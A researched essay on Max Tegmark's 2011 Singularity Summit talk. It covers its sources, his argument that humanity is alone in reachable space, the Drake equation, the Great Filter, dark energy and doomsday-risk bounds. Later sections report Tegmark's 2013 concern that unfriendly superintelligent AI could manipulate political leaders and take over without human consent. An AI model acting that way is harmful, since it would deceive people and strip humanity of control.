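# Max Tegmark's 2011 Singularity Summit talk, "The Future of Life: A Cosmic Perspective"

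## The talk, its setting and the surviving record

Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the talk "The Future of Life: A Cosmic Perspective" at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011. He said that humanity is probably alone in the part of the universe it can reach, and that it is a danger to itself. Together, these claims imply that human survival matters on a cosmic scale.

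Tegmark later became one of the best-known campaigners on the risks of artificial intelligence. He and four others founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in 2014, and his book *Life 3.0* came out in 2017. This work is probably why people still look up the talk. It also makes the talk easy to misread, because people may read his later views on AI into what he said as a cosmologist in 2011.

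### The Singularity Summit

The Summit was a yearly two-day conference on technology and the long-run future. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded it in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. According to the conference archive, MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, the first meeting was at Stanford University, the next two were also in the San Francisco Bay Area, and from 2009 the event alternated between New York and the Bay Area. A typical year had about 25 speakers and an audience of more than 800.

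The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, set out the idea in a 1993 essay. *The future cometh* (2011), the science news site PhysOrg's two-part account of the Summit, reproduces his definition. Vinge expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence in one of four ways. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked with computers that they count as superhuman. Or biology might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge's definition therefore doesn't require artificial intelligence, though most people who use the word "Singularity" have AI in mind.

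Superintelligence is a narrower term, meaning an intelligence far beyond the human level in nearly every kind of mental task. A machine slightly better than people at most things would meet Vinge's standard but would not be a superintelligence.

People already used "Singularity" loosely in 2011. *Jason Silva, Christof Koch, Jaan Tallinn* (2011), a blog post that introduces three of the Summit's lectures, calls it the moment when machines become conscious. That is different from machines surpassing human intelligence, since a machine might outthink everyone without having any experiences. The post describes the Summit's purpose as providing an academic forum for "big picture" questions in industry, economics and ethics. It also summarizes the forecast behind the event, from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil had extended exponential trends in technology and concluded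 that the Singularity would arrive within a few decades.

### The 2011 programme

The 2011 Summit took place on 15 and 16 October at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan. MIRI's archive has 24 items for that year. Kurzweil gave the opening address. In February IBM's Watson computer had beaten Ken Jennings, the record-holding champion, at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Jennings spoke about Watson at the Summit, as did David Ferrucci, who led the team that built it, and Dan Cerutti, whose job at IBM was to sell it. Other speakers included Thiel, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, the novelist David Brin, the economist Tyler Cowen, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

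Going by the titles, fewer than half of the items were about AI or robots. Other talks covered longevity, regrowing human tissue, the history of Bayes' theorem and the economic crisis.

Those who did discuss AI, though, were mostly confident and thought in terms of decades or less. According to *The future cometh*, Kurzweil spent much of his address on evidence that he took to support his earlier projections. In an Australian broadcast interview that year, he had predicted that computers would take about 20 more years to match human emotional intelligence, which he regarded as the most complicated thing people do. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a young MIT scientist, seems to have been alone in suggesting that a human-level AI on a global scale could emerge from high-frequency trading, and might already have done so.

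The second part of *The future cometh* (2011) covers two more talks of this kind. Koch favoured integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with a system's capacity to integrate information, and saw it as a blueprint for building sentient machines. Dileep George and Scott Brown, founders of a start-up called Vicarious, described but did not demonstrate vision software that would understand images as people do and later extend to the other senses.

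Not everyone at the summit shared the optimism. Yudkowsky spoke on open problems in "friendly" AI, the work of ensuring that a very capable machine has goals that are good for people. Cowen argued that the economy was stagnating, which is nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's thesis. *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011*, written by an audience member, used the words "hyper-optimistic" and "muddled", and expressed a hope not to hear "exponential" in conversation for a few days.

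Tegmark's subject fitted awkwardly into this programme because he thought in billions of years, while Kurzweil was arguing about the next 20 years.

### Tegmark in 2011

Tegmark appeared in the speaker lists as an MIT cosmologist. He worked on measurements of the early universe and of how galaxies cluster, and was not yet an AI researcher. He was also scientific director of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which he and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre had started in 2005 to fund research on the foundations of physics.

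The best surviving description of Tegmark's public profile from around this time is the short biography in the Oxford Martin School's *The future of life* (2013), a notice for a lecture he gave at Oxford. It mentions more than 200 publications, on topics from the evolution of the universe to quantum mechanics, and a share in *Science* magazine's "Breakthrough of the Year" for 2003. It does not mention AI. The biography lists him as an associate professor, but the line above it lists him as a full professor, so someone probably reused an older text. This makes it weaker evidence about 2013 but hardly matters for 2011, since an older text would be closer to the date of the Summit.

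One entry in the biography relates to the talk's subject: "Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?", a 2005 *Nature* paper by Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The subject was therefore not new to Tegmark when he came to New York, though his professional reputation was based on other work. Bostrom had spoken at the first Summit, in 2006, on AI and existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

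### Recordings and reports

MIRI's archive has an audio recording of the talk. The video was online by 1 December 2011, when the blogger Nikola Danaylov, who had been in the audience, embedded it with some 20 others in *The Complete 2011 Singularity Summit Video Collection* (Danaylov, 2011). He did not comment on what Tegmark said.

MIRI has transcripts for six of the 24 items of 2011, but not for Tegmark's talk. The six are the talks by Thiel, Tallinn, Yudkowsky, the longevity writer Sonia Arrison and the science writer Sharon Bertsch McGrayne, and the session on selling Watson. Volunteers did much of the transcription, and some of them announced their plans under an index of all the Summit talks, the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. For 2011 they signed up for Kurzweil, Wolfram, Arrison and the sceptic Michael Shermer, but nobody there offered to do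 Tegmark. There is no sign that anyone transcribed his talk, though its absence from MIRI's archive does not prove that nobody did. The archive also has no transcript of Kurzweil's talk, which one volunteer marked as done.

Press and blog coverage largely omitted Tegmark too. The two-part PhysOrg account leaves him out. *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011* covers a dozen speakers and even includes Jennings's joke about climbing inside Watson, but it doesn't mention Tegmark. The blogger who posted three favourite lectures listed him among the speakers but chose Silva, Koch and Tallinn. These omissions don't show whether the talk was good or bad, though they do mean that very few people wrote down what was in it.

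Two who did were a reporter for Singularity Hub, a technology news site, and Giulio Prisco, a writer on futurist subjects. Their reports are short. They agree on the general course of the talk, which went roughly as follows:

1. Tegmark began with the long time scale, asking the audience to think about life over cosmic history and not over the next few decades.
2. He went through possible ends of the universe. (Cosmologists have several candidates, among them an expansion that goes on cooling for ever and a collapse back into a dense state.)
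3. He asked whether humanity is alone.
4. He ended with the danger that humanity poses to itself, which is to say with existential risk of our own making.

The reports differ on the third point. In one, Tegmark doubts that life exists elsewhere at all. In the other, he claims only that we are probably alone in the region we can access.

These statements are very different, because the universe may be far larger than the part we can see, and perhaps infinite. Anyone who doubts that there is life anywhere else in it is making a claim about places no telescope will ever reach. The smaller claim does not cover those places. It may also allow for microbes nearby, if "alone" means only that there is no other civilization.

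The two-line summary of the talk doesn't reliably show whether "the region we can access" means the observable universe or the much smaller region we could travel to. *We're Not Insignificant After All* (Tegmark, 2007) defines the observable universe as "the spherical region from which light has had time to reach us" since the Big Bang. We could reach only a small part of it, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate and a probe that left today could never catch up with most of the galaxies whose old light we can see.

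Both reports support the claim that Tegmark doubted life exists in our own neighbourhood, because doubting that it exists anywhere else implies this. The sensible reading is that in 2011 he told the Summit that humanity is probably alone within the region it can reach. Any stronger claim rests on one reporter's paraphrase.

### The 2007 essay and the 2013 talk

With so little to go on, it is natural to fill in the talk from two other places where Tegmark covered similar ground.

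One is the essay just quoted. Edge, an online salon edited by the literary agent John Brockman, used to put a question to scientists and writers every year, and *What Are You Optimistic About?* (2007) drew 160 replies. A newspaper opinion page excerpted Tegmark's on 7 January 2007, along with contributions from Richard Dawkins and Steven Pinker. His view that advanced life is rare, and that the present century may decide its future, was therefore public more than four years before the Summit. The essay survives complete and in his own words, so it is much better evidence of what he thought than either report of the talk, but only of what he thought in 2007. The web page's byline can mislead about the date, because it now presents him as president of the Future of Life Institute and author of *Life 3.0*, neither of which existed when he wrote the piece. The older line beneath it reads "Physicist,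 MIT; Researcher, Precision Cosmology".

The other is the Oxford lecture of 10 June 2013, which had the same title as the Summit talk. Oxford's physics department hosted it with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on existential risk that Bostrom directed. A recording of this lecture also exists. The Institute's summary lists the growth of scientific knowledge, the cosmic background radiation (the faint afterglow of the Big Bang), the ultimate fate of the universe, and what people must do to survive and flourish. In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Tegmark's talk at Oxford*, viewers transcribed a few sentences of the lecture, with gaps, and argued about the rest.

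Tegmark discussed the fate of the universe and the survival of humanity in both years, and he very likely reused material, as speakers who repeat a title usually do. But the talks were almost 20 months apart, and we can't tell from the title which slides he added or dropped in between. The Oxford audience was also different, since one of his hosts worked professionally on existential risk.

A statement counts as part of the 2011 talk only if a source on that talk contains it. Statements known only from Tegmark's 2007 essay or his 2013 Oxford lecture belong to those years. Where the essay and the lecture agree, it is reasonable to guess that he held the same view in 2011, but this does not show that he expressed it in New York, and the guess should stay labelled as a guess. The rule matters most for AI. In the fragments from the Oxford lecture of June 2013, Tegmark names unfriendly AI, a very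 capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare, as the risk that worries him most. Anyone looking for the origins of the Future of Life Institute would most like to find that statement in the Summit talk, but it comes from the Oxford lecture.

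## The argument that humanity is alone and therefore matters

Tegmark's argument starts from astronomy and ends with a claim about value. Only the 2007 essay contains all of it. These are the premises, with the year in which each is on record:

1. Life could last for billions of years and spread through much of the universe. (The long time scale is on record for 2011, the spreading only for 2007.)
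2. Advanced life is very rare. (Both years. In 2007 Tegmark guessed that nobody else in the observable universe had got as far as building telescopes. The 2011 claim is the smaller one.)
3. Only conscious beings give the universe meaning. (2007.)
4. Technology now lets us either destroy ourselves or spread into space. (The danger is on record for 2011, the choice between the two only for 2007.)
5. So this century may settle the universe's future. (2007.)

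The premises about meaning and about this century are the ones that turn rarity and danger into a reason to feel important.

### How long life could last

The Sun will burn steadily for about 5 billion more years, but Earth will become uninhabitable sooner. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites models in which overheating or a lack of carbon dioxide kills the biosphere, or at least its land plants, 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now. Our descendants would have to leave Earth to survive longer than that.

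After that, the universe itself sets the limit. In a Big Chill, space expands forever, the stars burn out and everything cools. In a Big Rip, the expansion becomes so violent that at a definite date it tears apart galaxies, then planets, then atoms. Tegmark has also written about a more speculative ending, the Big Snap. If space consists of tiny grains and no new ones can form, stretching it would eventually make the grains big enough to disrupt atoms. In a Big Crunch, the expansion reverses and everything collapses.

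Whether the universe ends in a Big Chill, Big Rip or Big Crunch depends largely on dark energy, the unexplained property of empty space that makes the expansion accelerate. Physicists describe it by a number *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If *w* is exactly −1, dark energy keeps the same density as space grows, and we get the Big Chill. If *w* is above −1, dark energy thins out. If *w* stays below −1 forever, its density keeps growing, which can end in a Big Rip. One milder version, the "Little Rip" described in *A Spectrum of Cosmological Rips and Their Observational Signatures* (2025), has no final date, but the expansion still eventually pulls every bound object apart.

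In 2011 the standard assumption, now disputed, was that *w* is constant at −1. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies and uses a characteristic spacing between them to measure the expansion of the universe. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) used data from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars and found that a changing *w* fits better than a constant one. The preference was 3.1 sigma when DESI data were combined with measurements of the cosmic background radiation. Chance alone would produce a preference this strong about once in 500 times. Adding supernovae gave a preference of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernova sample. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery.

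The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, gives weaker support. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) reports a 2.2 sigma deviation from a constant using that survey alone, and 2.3 sigma with the DESI ruler added. The usual formula for this is

$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a)$$

where *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. The combined fit gives $w_0 = -0.84$ and $w_a = -0.53$. Put in numbers: when the universe was half its present size, *w* was about −1.1. It is −0.84 now. At twice the present size it would be −0.31, which is too weak to accelerate anything. The fitted trend therefore runs away from a Big Rip, and *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) argues separately that a limited spell below −1 is not enough to infer one. But the formula is a convenient way to fit past data, and nobody knows that it holds for the future.

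Not everyone accepts the trend. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) reports no departure from −1 when *w* is assumed never to change. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested in 2025 that the expansion isn't accelerating at all, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects that conclusion. A catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae, described in Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026), added to the evidence for change. The cosmologists Schilling interviewed in November 2026 for *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) still disagreed. Catherine Heymans was "very convinced" by the DESI result, while George Efstathiou was more confident that its interpretation is wrong than the DESI team was that it is right. Schilling calls a Big Crunch a remote possibility.

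The Big Chill is still the default, the Big Rip looks less likely than it might have in 2011, and none of these measurements tests the Big Snap. Tegmark's premise requires only billions of years, which a crunch in the distant future would still allow. The new results may matter more for the phrase "the region we can access". If the acceleration stopped, that region would grow, and the claim that we are alone in it would cover more space.

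### Fermi's question and the Drake equation

At lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, meaning alien civilizations. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 100 times older than that, so a civilization that started before ours has had ample time to get here. Tegmark used this argument in 2007 and rejected the idea that the others are all staying hidden. He argued that once one species starts to expand, the rest can't safely ignore it. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled that they have found none, since they have searched so little of the sky. This is a good explanation for the lack of signals but a weaker one for the lack of ships, which would have come to us.

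The usual way to estimate how many civilizations we should expect is the Drake equation:

$$N = R_* f_p n_e f_l f_i f_c L$$

The number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way, *N*, is the product of the yearly rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fraction of those planets on which life starts, the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable. Astronomers have decent estimates for the star and planet terms. The fraction of habitable planets on which life starts could be nearly one, or so small that life has started only once.

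In the 2013 Oxford lecture, Tegmark represented this ignorance with a flat logarithmic prior. A prior is how strongly you believe each possibility before looking at the evidence. "Flat" and "logarithmic" mean that every power of ten gets the same share of belief, so our nearest neighbours are as likely to be between $10^{30}$ and $10^{31}$ metres away as between $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$. This is reasonable when even the order of magnitude is unknown. It also favours great distances, because they span so many powers of ten.

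How strongly it favours them depends on where the scale stops. Suppose we start at $10^{17}$ metres, about ten light years. The observable universe has a radius of about $10^{26.6}$ metres, so 9.6 powers of ten lie inside it. The chance of having neighbours there is 9.6 divided by the total number of powers of ten we allow:

| Ceiling on the distance | Powers of ten allowed | Chance of neighbours in the observable universe |
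|---|---|---|
| $10^{26.6}$ m | 9.6 | 100% |
| $10^{40}$ m | 23 | 42% |
| $10^{100}$ m | 83 | 12% |
| $10^{1000}$ m | 983 | 1% |

The biology and astronomy are the same in every row. A viewer of the Oxford lecture objected on LessWrong that Tegmark's scale had a natural bottom but no top, which biased it towards the largest distances. The viewer proposed a cut-off at the edge of the observable universe. That can't be right either, because it guarantees neighbours inside the edge, as the top row shows. But the viewer was right about the bias, and "we are probably alone" follows from this prior only if the ceiling is high.

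*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) makes the same objection to the version of the argument in Tegmark's 2014 book. If physics sets the lower limit on the probability that intelligence arises on a planet, the limit is so tiny that the chance of aliens in the observable universe, before any evidence, is about 1 in $10^{122}$. No evidence could then persuade you that they exist, because hallucination would always be a likelier explanation. Lacki instead spreads belief over the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, 10 conditions give odds of about 1 in 1,000 and 100 give about 1 in $10^{30}$. This gives an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe, and between 1.4% and 47% under other assumptions. These results still favor Tegmark's conclusion that we are alone, but with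 less confidence than he has.

A more informative approach is to put what scientists know into the Drake equation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show why single best guesses mislead. In the example, nine unknown factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the midpoint of 0.1 gives one civilization per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

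They then used realistic ranges, including one for the origin of life with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Before considering that we see no aliens, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the Milky Way and 38% for the observable universe. Taking this into account raised the estimates to 53–99.6% and 39–85%. The low figures are based only on failed searches of nearby stars, while the high figures assume that civilizations spread and that we would have noticed them.

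Sandberg and colleagues still rely on priors, since the width of that range for the origin of life is itself a judgement, but it is one a chemist can argue with, which is an improvement. By their figures, Tegmark's 2007 guess about the whole observable universe is plausible but far from secure. His 2011 claim covers only the region we could travel to, which is larger than the galaxy and smaller than the observable universe, so its odds should fall between the figures for those two and are somewhat better than the odds for the 2007 guess.

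### Is the hardest step behind us?

If no civilization has spread through the galaxy, something must usually prevent it. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) used that name for whatever makes dead matter so unlikely to become a civilization that spreads through space. He listed nine steps, at least one of which must be very hard: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosion of colonization.

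Tegmark asked his audience whether the hardest step lies behind us or ahead. Suppose one in a million of the roughly $10^{21}$ stars in the visible universe produces a species like ours. Then $10^{15}$ species have reached our stage and none has visibly spread, so our own chances would be dreadful. If only one star in $10^{21}$ gets this far, we may be the first, and we can infer nothing about our prospects from the silence. This is why Hanson thinks evidence of aliens would probably be bad news. Fossils of life that began independently on Mars would also be bad news, because they would suggest that the early steps are easy. If the filter is ahead of us, Bostrom's *Where Are They?* allows that we could reach it in the coming decades as well as the coming millennia.

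There is a wrinkle here for Tegmark. If we are alone because life hardly ever starts, the filter is behind us, and the empty sky is no reason to expect disaster. Sandberg and colleagues draw exactly this conclusion: most of the uncertainty is about the origin of life, so that is where the silence should make us lower our estimates, and it is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. Rarity therefore raises the stakes without raising the odds of losing. Anyone who wants to show that humanity is in danger has to do it from the dangers themselves. (Unfriendly AI is an odd candidate for the filter anyway. As a LessWrong commenter noted, machines that replaced their makers and went on expanding would be visible.)

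The case for hard steps in our past goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. Evolution and the burning of the Sun have no obvious connection, so it is surprising that their timescales are so close. Carter's explanation was that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that on the rare planets where it evolves in time, it tends to appear late in the time available.

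Hanson illustrates the statistics with locks. You have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, which would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail, but when you succeed, the last three take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, so their times no longer reflect how hard each one was. Hard steps should therefore look roughly evenly spaced in the fossil record, and the main candidates more or less do.

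Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. The case for hard steps relies on each candidate, such as complex cells or photosynthesis that releases oxygen, seeming to have happened only once, but something can happen once without being improbable. The first lineage to succeed may take all the available room, or change the planet so that the step can't happen again. Life may have prevented its own second origin by filling the air with oxygen, which would have ruined the chemistry from which it began. Or the step may have happened several times, and the other lineages died out without a trace. Humans may have arrived late because geology and microbes took that long to make Earth fit for complex life, and later for humans.

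Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, but if they are right, the past steps look easier. The filter could then lie ahead of us, which would make our situation more dangerous than Tegmark's argument implies. Or there could be no filter because civilizations are common and hard to notice, in which case his premise that we are alone would be false. Mills and colleagues' case is strongest for the later steps, where there are fossils and living relatives to compare. It does less to narrow the range for the origin of life, on which Sandberg and colleagues mostly rely.

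### Natural and man-made catastrophes

Tegmark had already studied one class of dangers, natural catastrophes. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the extended version of their *Nature* paper, that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years is not by itself evidence that such catastrophes are rare. Observers can exist only on planets that have not been destroyed, so they will always find a history of survival, however lucky they had to be.

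They looked for evidence that luck couldn't distort. For many disasters, the survival of the other planets and very old stars was enough. Vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics would spread at the speed of light and give no warning, was harder to assess, so they used the date of Earth's formation. If such bubbles were common, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is rather late. They multiplied the estimated rate of planet formation at each time *t* by the chance $e^{-t/\tau}$ of a region surviving that long, and asked which values of $\tau$, the average time between catastrophes, would make a planet forming as late as Earth too surprising. They excluded values below 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence, and so concluded that sterilizing catastrophes occur at most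 about once per billion years.

The physicist Adrian Kent replied, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that the derivation contains a fundamental error. If planets are destroyed at a constant rate, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive the next 4 billion years, so Earth's formation date is not evidence of what that rate is. The calculation works only for catastrophes that also prevent planets from forming later in the same place. Kent is clearly right about asteroids and supernovae. Vacuum decay, the case for which the method was most needed, seems to be an exception because it would ruin a region whether or not a planet had formed there yet.

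Even if the bound holds, it doesn't cover the dangers in Tegmark's talk. It rests on a rate that has stayed roughly constant for billions of years and doesn't depend on what people do. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945 and engineered pathogens for less time than that, so the ages of planets can't be used to estimate the risk from either. Tegmark and Bostrom state this limit themselves. They make an exception for particle accelerators, because cosmic rays have long produced the same kinds of collisions, and put that risk below 1 in $10^{12}$ per year, which they call "reassuringly small". Kent disputes both the number and whether it is reassuring, because the loss would include all future generations. That objection is awkward for Tegmark, who believes those generations might fill the cosmos.

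The paper nevertheless supports the 2011 talk in one respect. If natural events are unlikely to wipe out humanity soon, then humans would probably be the cause of any extinction that does happen soon.

### Does being alone make us matter?

Tegmark writes that the galaxies are beautiful "to us — and only us", and he argues that this makes Earth the most significant place in the observable universe.

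If astronomers found a civilization ten billion light years away tomorrow, nobody's pain would hurt less and no one's child would be worth less. Whatever value human lives have doesn't come from a shortage of other lives, and rarity alone doesn't make something valuable.

Neighbours would also change how much depends on our survival. Burning the last copy of a book does more damage than burning one of thousands, although the text is no better for being the last. Our extinction would be a catastrophe for us and our descendants either way, but the galaxies might still come alive if others could fill them, and would stay empty if nobody else could. Being alone therefore makes us harder to replace, which is enough for Tegmark's practical conclusion without the claim that we give the stars their meaning. The conclusion does depend on the judgement that a universe full of life would be better than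 an empty one, which astronomy can't establish.

Tegmark's guess that we are alone is only about beings that build telescopes, but his claim about meaning is about all conscious beings. If a distant planet had animals that could see and suffer but didn't build telescopes, his guess could still be true, but his conclusion that without us nothing would matter to anyone would be false.

The irreplaceability argument depends on who can reach these galaxies, so the size of the whole universe makes little difference to it. If the universe is infinite, there are surely other civilizations somewhere, but they can't get here. The argument therefore needs only the modest 2011 claim.

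### The most significant century

Tegmark went further in 2007 and called this "arguably" the most significant century in the history of our universe. He argued that we will soon be able to destroy ourselves or to seed the cosmos, and that the situation is too unstable to last another hundred years.

Some readers on LessWrong, where someone reposted the essay, were not persuaded. One wasn't sure which technology, other than superintelligent machines, Tegmark expected to destroy us within a century. Another disliked the word "bottleneck", which the person who reposted the essay had used for the idea, because a bottleneck has wider parts on both sides and it is hard to see what was wide before us. A third thought that aliens might be hiding deliberately, perhaps out of fear that they live in a simulation, in which case what happens here would not decide the future of everything we can see.

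The person who posted it answered those who regarded the claim as science fiction by arguing that it is weaker than the Singularity hypothesis and would hold even if smarter-than-human AI turned out to be impossible. The claim requires only that people will soon be able to wreck their civilization or leave the planet, by whatever engineering works.

That reply separates the claim from AI but does less to justify the word "century". If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, we have a 90% chance of surviving a hundred years, and that chance falls to 37% only after about a thousand. For a single century to be that dangerous, the risk has to be around 1% a year. For the century to decide the hopeful outcome, self-sustaining settlements would have to exist by the end of it, and Hanson allowed up to a million years for the expansion to begin. Without numbers like these, the argument supports only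 a decisive period of unknown length that we may have entered.

Even then, if life began only once in the observable universe, its origin has an equal claim to being "most significant", because a badly timed asteroid could have destroyed it in the pond or vent where it started and prevented all later life. Unlike humans today, nothing alive then could have done anything about the threat.

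## What Tegmark anticipated about superintelligence

Neither written report of the 2011 talk attributes any claim about AI to Tegmark. In one, he suggests that we may be our own greatest threat, but this could refer to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases as well as to machines. The audio in MIRI's archive may contain more, but until someone transcribes it, there is no basis for saying that he expressed a view on superintelligence in the talk.

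Tegmark may still have discussed AI in the 2011 talk, since two people writing short reports on a busy conference could have left it out. Even specialists in existential risk left it out when summarizing his 2013 Oxford lecture, in which he named unfriendly AI as the risk he worried about most. The Future of Humanity Institute's summary of that lecture doesn't mention AI, and The Kurzweil Library's *Max Tegmark* (2013), a notice on Ray Kurzweil's website, repeats the summary word for word.

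A LessWrong discussion of the 2011 videos, *official videos from the singularity summit*, offers slight further evidence. A commenter was glad to see "high status people like Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn" publicly support work towards a good Singularity. Tegmark may have said something to that effect, or the commenter may have inferred his support from his presence at the Summit. When the commenter asked how Tegmark had come to this view, someone replied with a passage from his 2007 essay and nothing from the talk.

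### Evolved minds and built minds

The 2007 essay argues that because atoms can form humans, who think and feel, the laws of physics should also permit far more advanced conscious beings. Machines were already catching up with humans at some tasks. A month before Tegmark wrote the essay, the program Deep Fritz beat the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

Tegmark thought that superintelligent beings could probably arise only in two steps. Natural selection first produces intelligent animals, and those animals then build minds more advanced than their own, which can go on improving themselves. He doesn't explain why there is no shorter route, but a plausible reason is that natural selection needs things that copy themselves, and it works through small changes, each of which has to survive. A computer chip doesn't copy itself, and somebody has to build the factory that makes it.

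Tegmark thought that artificial minds, free of the limits of human bodies, could settle much of the observable universe. He said "the question isn't if it can happen, but if it will happen".

The 2007 essay reflects Edge's question, which asked contributors what they were optimistic about. Advanced machines appear in it only as a way for life to spread. Tegmark says that technology will let us destroy ourselves, but he doesn't list AI among the means. He also writes that the evolved beings "choose to pass on the torch of life", which assumes a willing handover. He doesn't mention that machines might take over without consent, and this is the biggest difference between the essay and what he said in 2013.

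### Unfriendly AI in 2013

At Oxford, Tegmark picked unfriendly AI from a list of existential risks and said that "we really don't know" how it would turn out. The viewer who transcribed this added in brackets that he meant the impact of an AI that could improve itself very rapidly. Tegmark argued that because we don't know, we should put at least a little thought into it. He said the problem was getting "way too little attention", with a few exceptions such as the Future of Humanity Institute, and that he also worried about it as a father.

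Tegmark's position was modest. He didn't claim that AI would probably kill us, and someone who put the chance at a few percent could have said the same things.

He went further in Edge's *Life As We Know It*, an undated essay that mentions an event of 2012 and probably comes from early 2013. He had "little doubt" that computers could come to beat us at every task. He reported that many experts were sceptical and that Kurzweil expected it by 2030, but he didn't take a side on timing. He thought the effects would be "explosive" if it happened, because superhuman machines could rapidly design even better machines, an argument the mathematician Irving Good had made in 1965. Tegmark thought that whoever or whatever controlled the machines would soon outsmart the financial markets, out-invent human researchers and manipulate political leaders. Merging with the machines might not save us, he thought,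 since it could feel "more like a hostile corporate takeover".

Tegmark thought our attitude toward superintelligent machines should depend on whether they would be our descendants or our conquerors. Parents can be proud of a child who outdoes them, but not if that child is a brilliant mass murderer. He thought machines would be more like descendants if they kept the goals we care about most and replaced or absorbed us slowly.

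Tegmark also suggested that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime, we should spend at least 1% of GDP on studying it and deciding what to do. For the United States alone, that would have been about $170 billion a year. Spending 1% of everything to avoid a 1% chance of losing everything breaks even only if the spending removes the whole risk. He also allowed that a singularity might go well, so a 1% chance of one means a smaller chance of losing everything. On the other hand, GDP is a single year's output, while "everything" includes all later years. Someone who believes that the future of the cosmos is at stake should therefore be willing to spend much more than 1% of GDP, if the spending reduces the risk.

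### Machines that might feel nothing

Tegmark's second fear was that robots without consciousness would replace conscious life. In the Oxford lecture he described robots that perceive the world and appear conscious but have no experiences, which philosophers call zombies. This future could look like a success, because the robots could be kind, share all our goals and inherit the galaxies with our approval. But nobody would be left to notice the mistake, and if only conscious beings give the universe meaning, as he had argued in 2007, a universe full of zombies would be as meaningless as an empty one.

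One viewer on LessWrong took Tegmark to mean that if an AI replaced us, he would at least want it to be conscious, even if its goals were pointless. The same viewer thought, but wasn't sure, that Yudkowsky had the opposite fear, that AIs might be conscious. Both fears make sense. A conscious program could suffer, and its makers might delete it without realising that they had killed someone.

Another viewer thought Tegmark was making "a little bit of a retreat". Tegmark had long believed that consciousness is the way information feels when being processed. If that holds for all information processing, zombie robots are impossible, because a robot that perceives is processing information and so must feel something. The viewer complained that Tegmark hadn't explained how perception differs from awareness.

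The lecture looks more like a step towards a narrower view of consciousness than a retreat, since Tegmark had never said that all processing feels like something to a similar degree. In the 2007 essay, he wrote that there are many levels and types of consciousness, and that our own type arises only in certain highly complex systems. The January after the lecture, *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (Tegmark, 2014) made this idea more specific. It explores four principles that might distinguish conscious matter from solids, liquids and gases: information, integration, independence and dynamics. Integration, the core of the theory that Koch had defended at the 2011 Summit, means roughly that a system's parts form a whole that can't be split into independent pieces. Zombies would then be possible after all, because two machines could behave identically although only one was integrated.

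Tegmark still thought zombies were the less likely outcome. In the Edge essay, he expects advanced machines to be conscious in their own way. They would fear death less than we do because they could make backups, and they would feel less like separate individuals because they could copy each other's memories. He could consistently think this likely and still worry, because so much would be lost if he were wrong.

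### Kurzweil's dates and Yudkowsky's problem

Kurzweil made testable claims. The abstract of one of his talks, in The Kurzweil Library's *The Singularity Summit* (2011), predicts that three-dimensional molecular computing will provide the hardware for human-level AI "well before 2030". The page lists it under the 2011 Summit, but MIRI lists the talk under 2009, so the forecast is probably two years older. Kurzweil seems to have been wrong about the technology, since today's AI runs on silicon chips, but his deadline looks far more plausible now than it did then.

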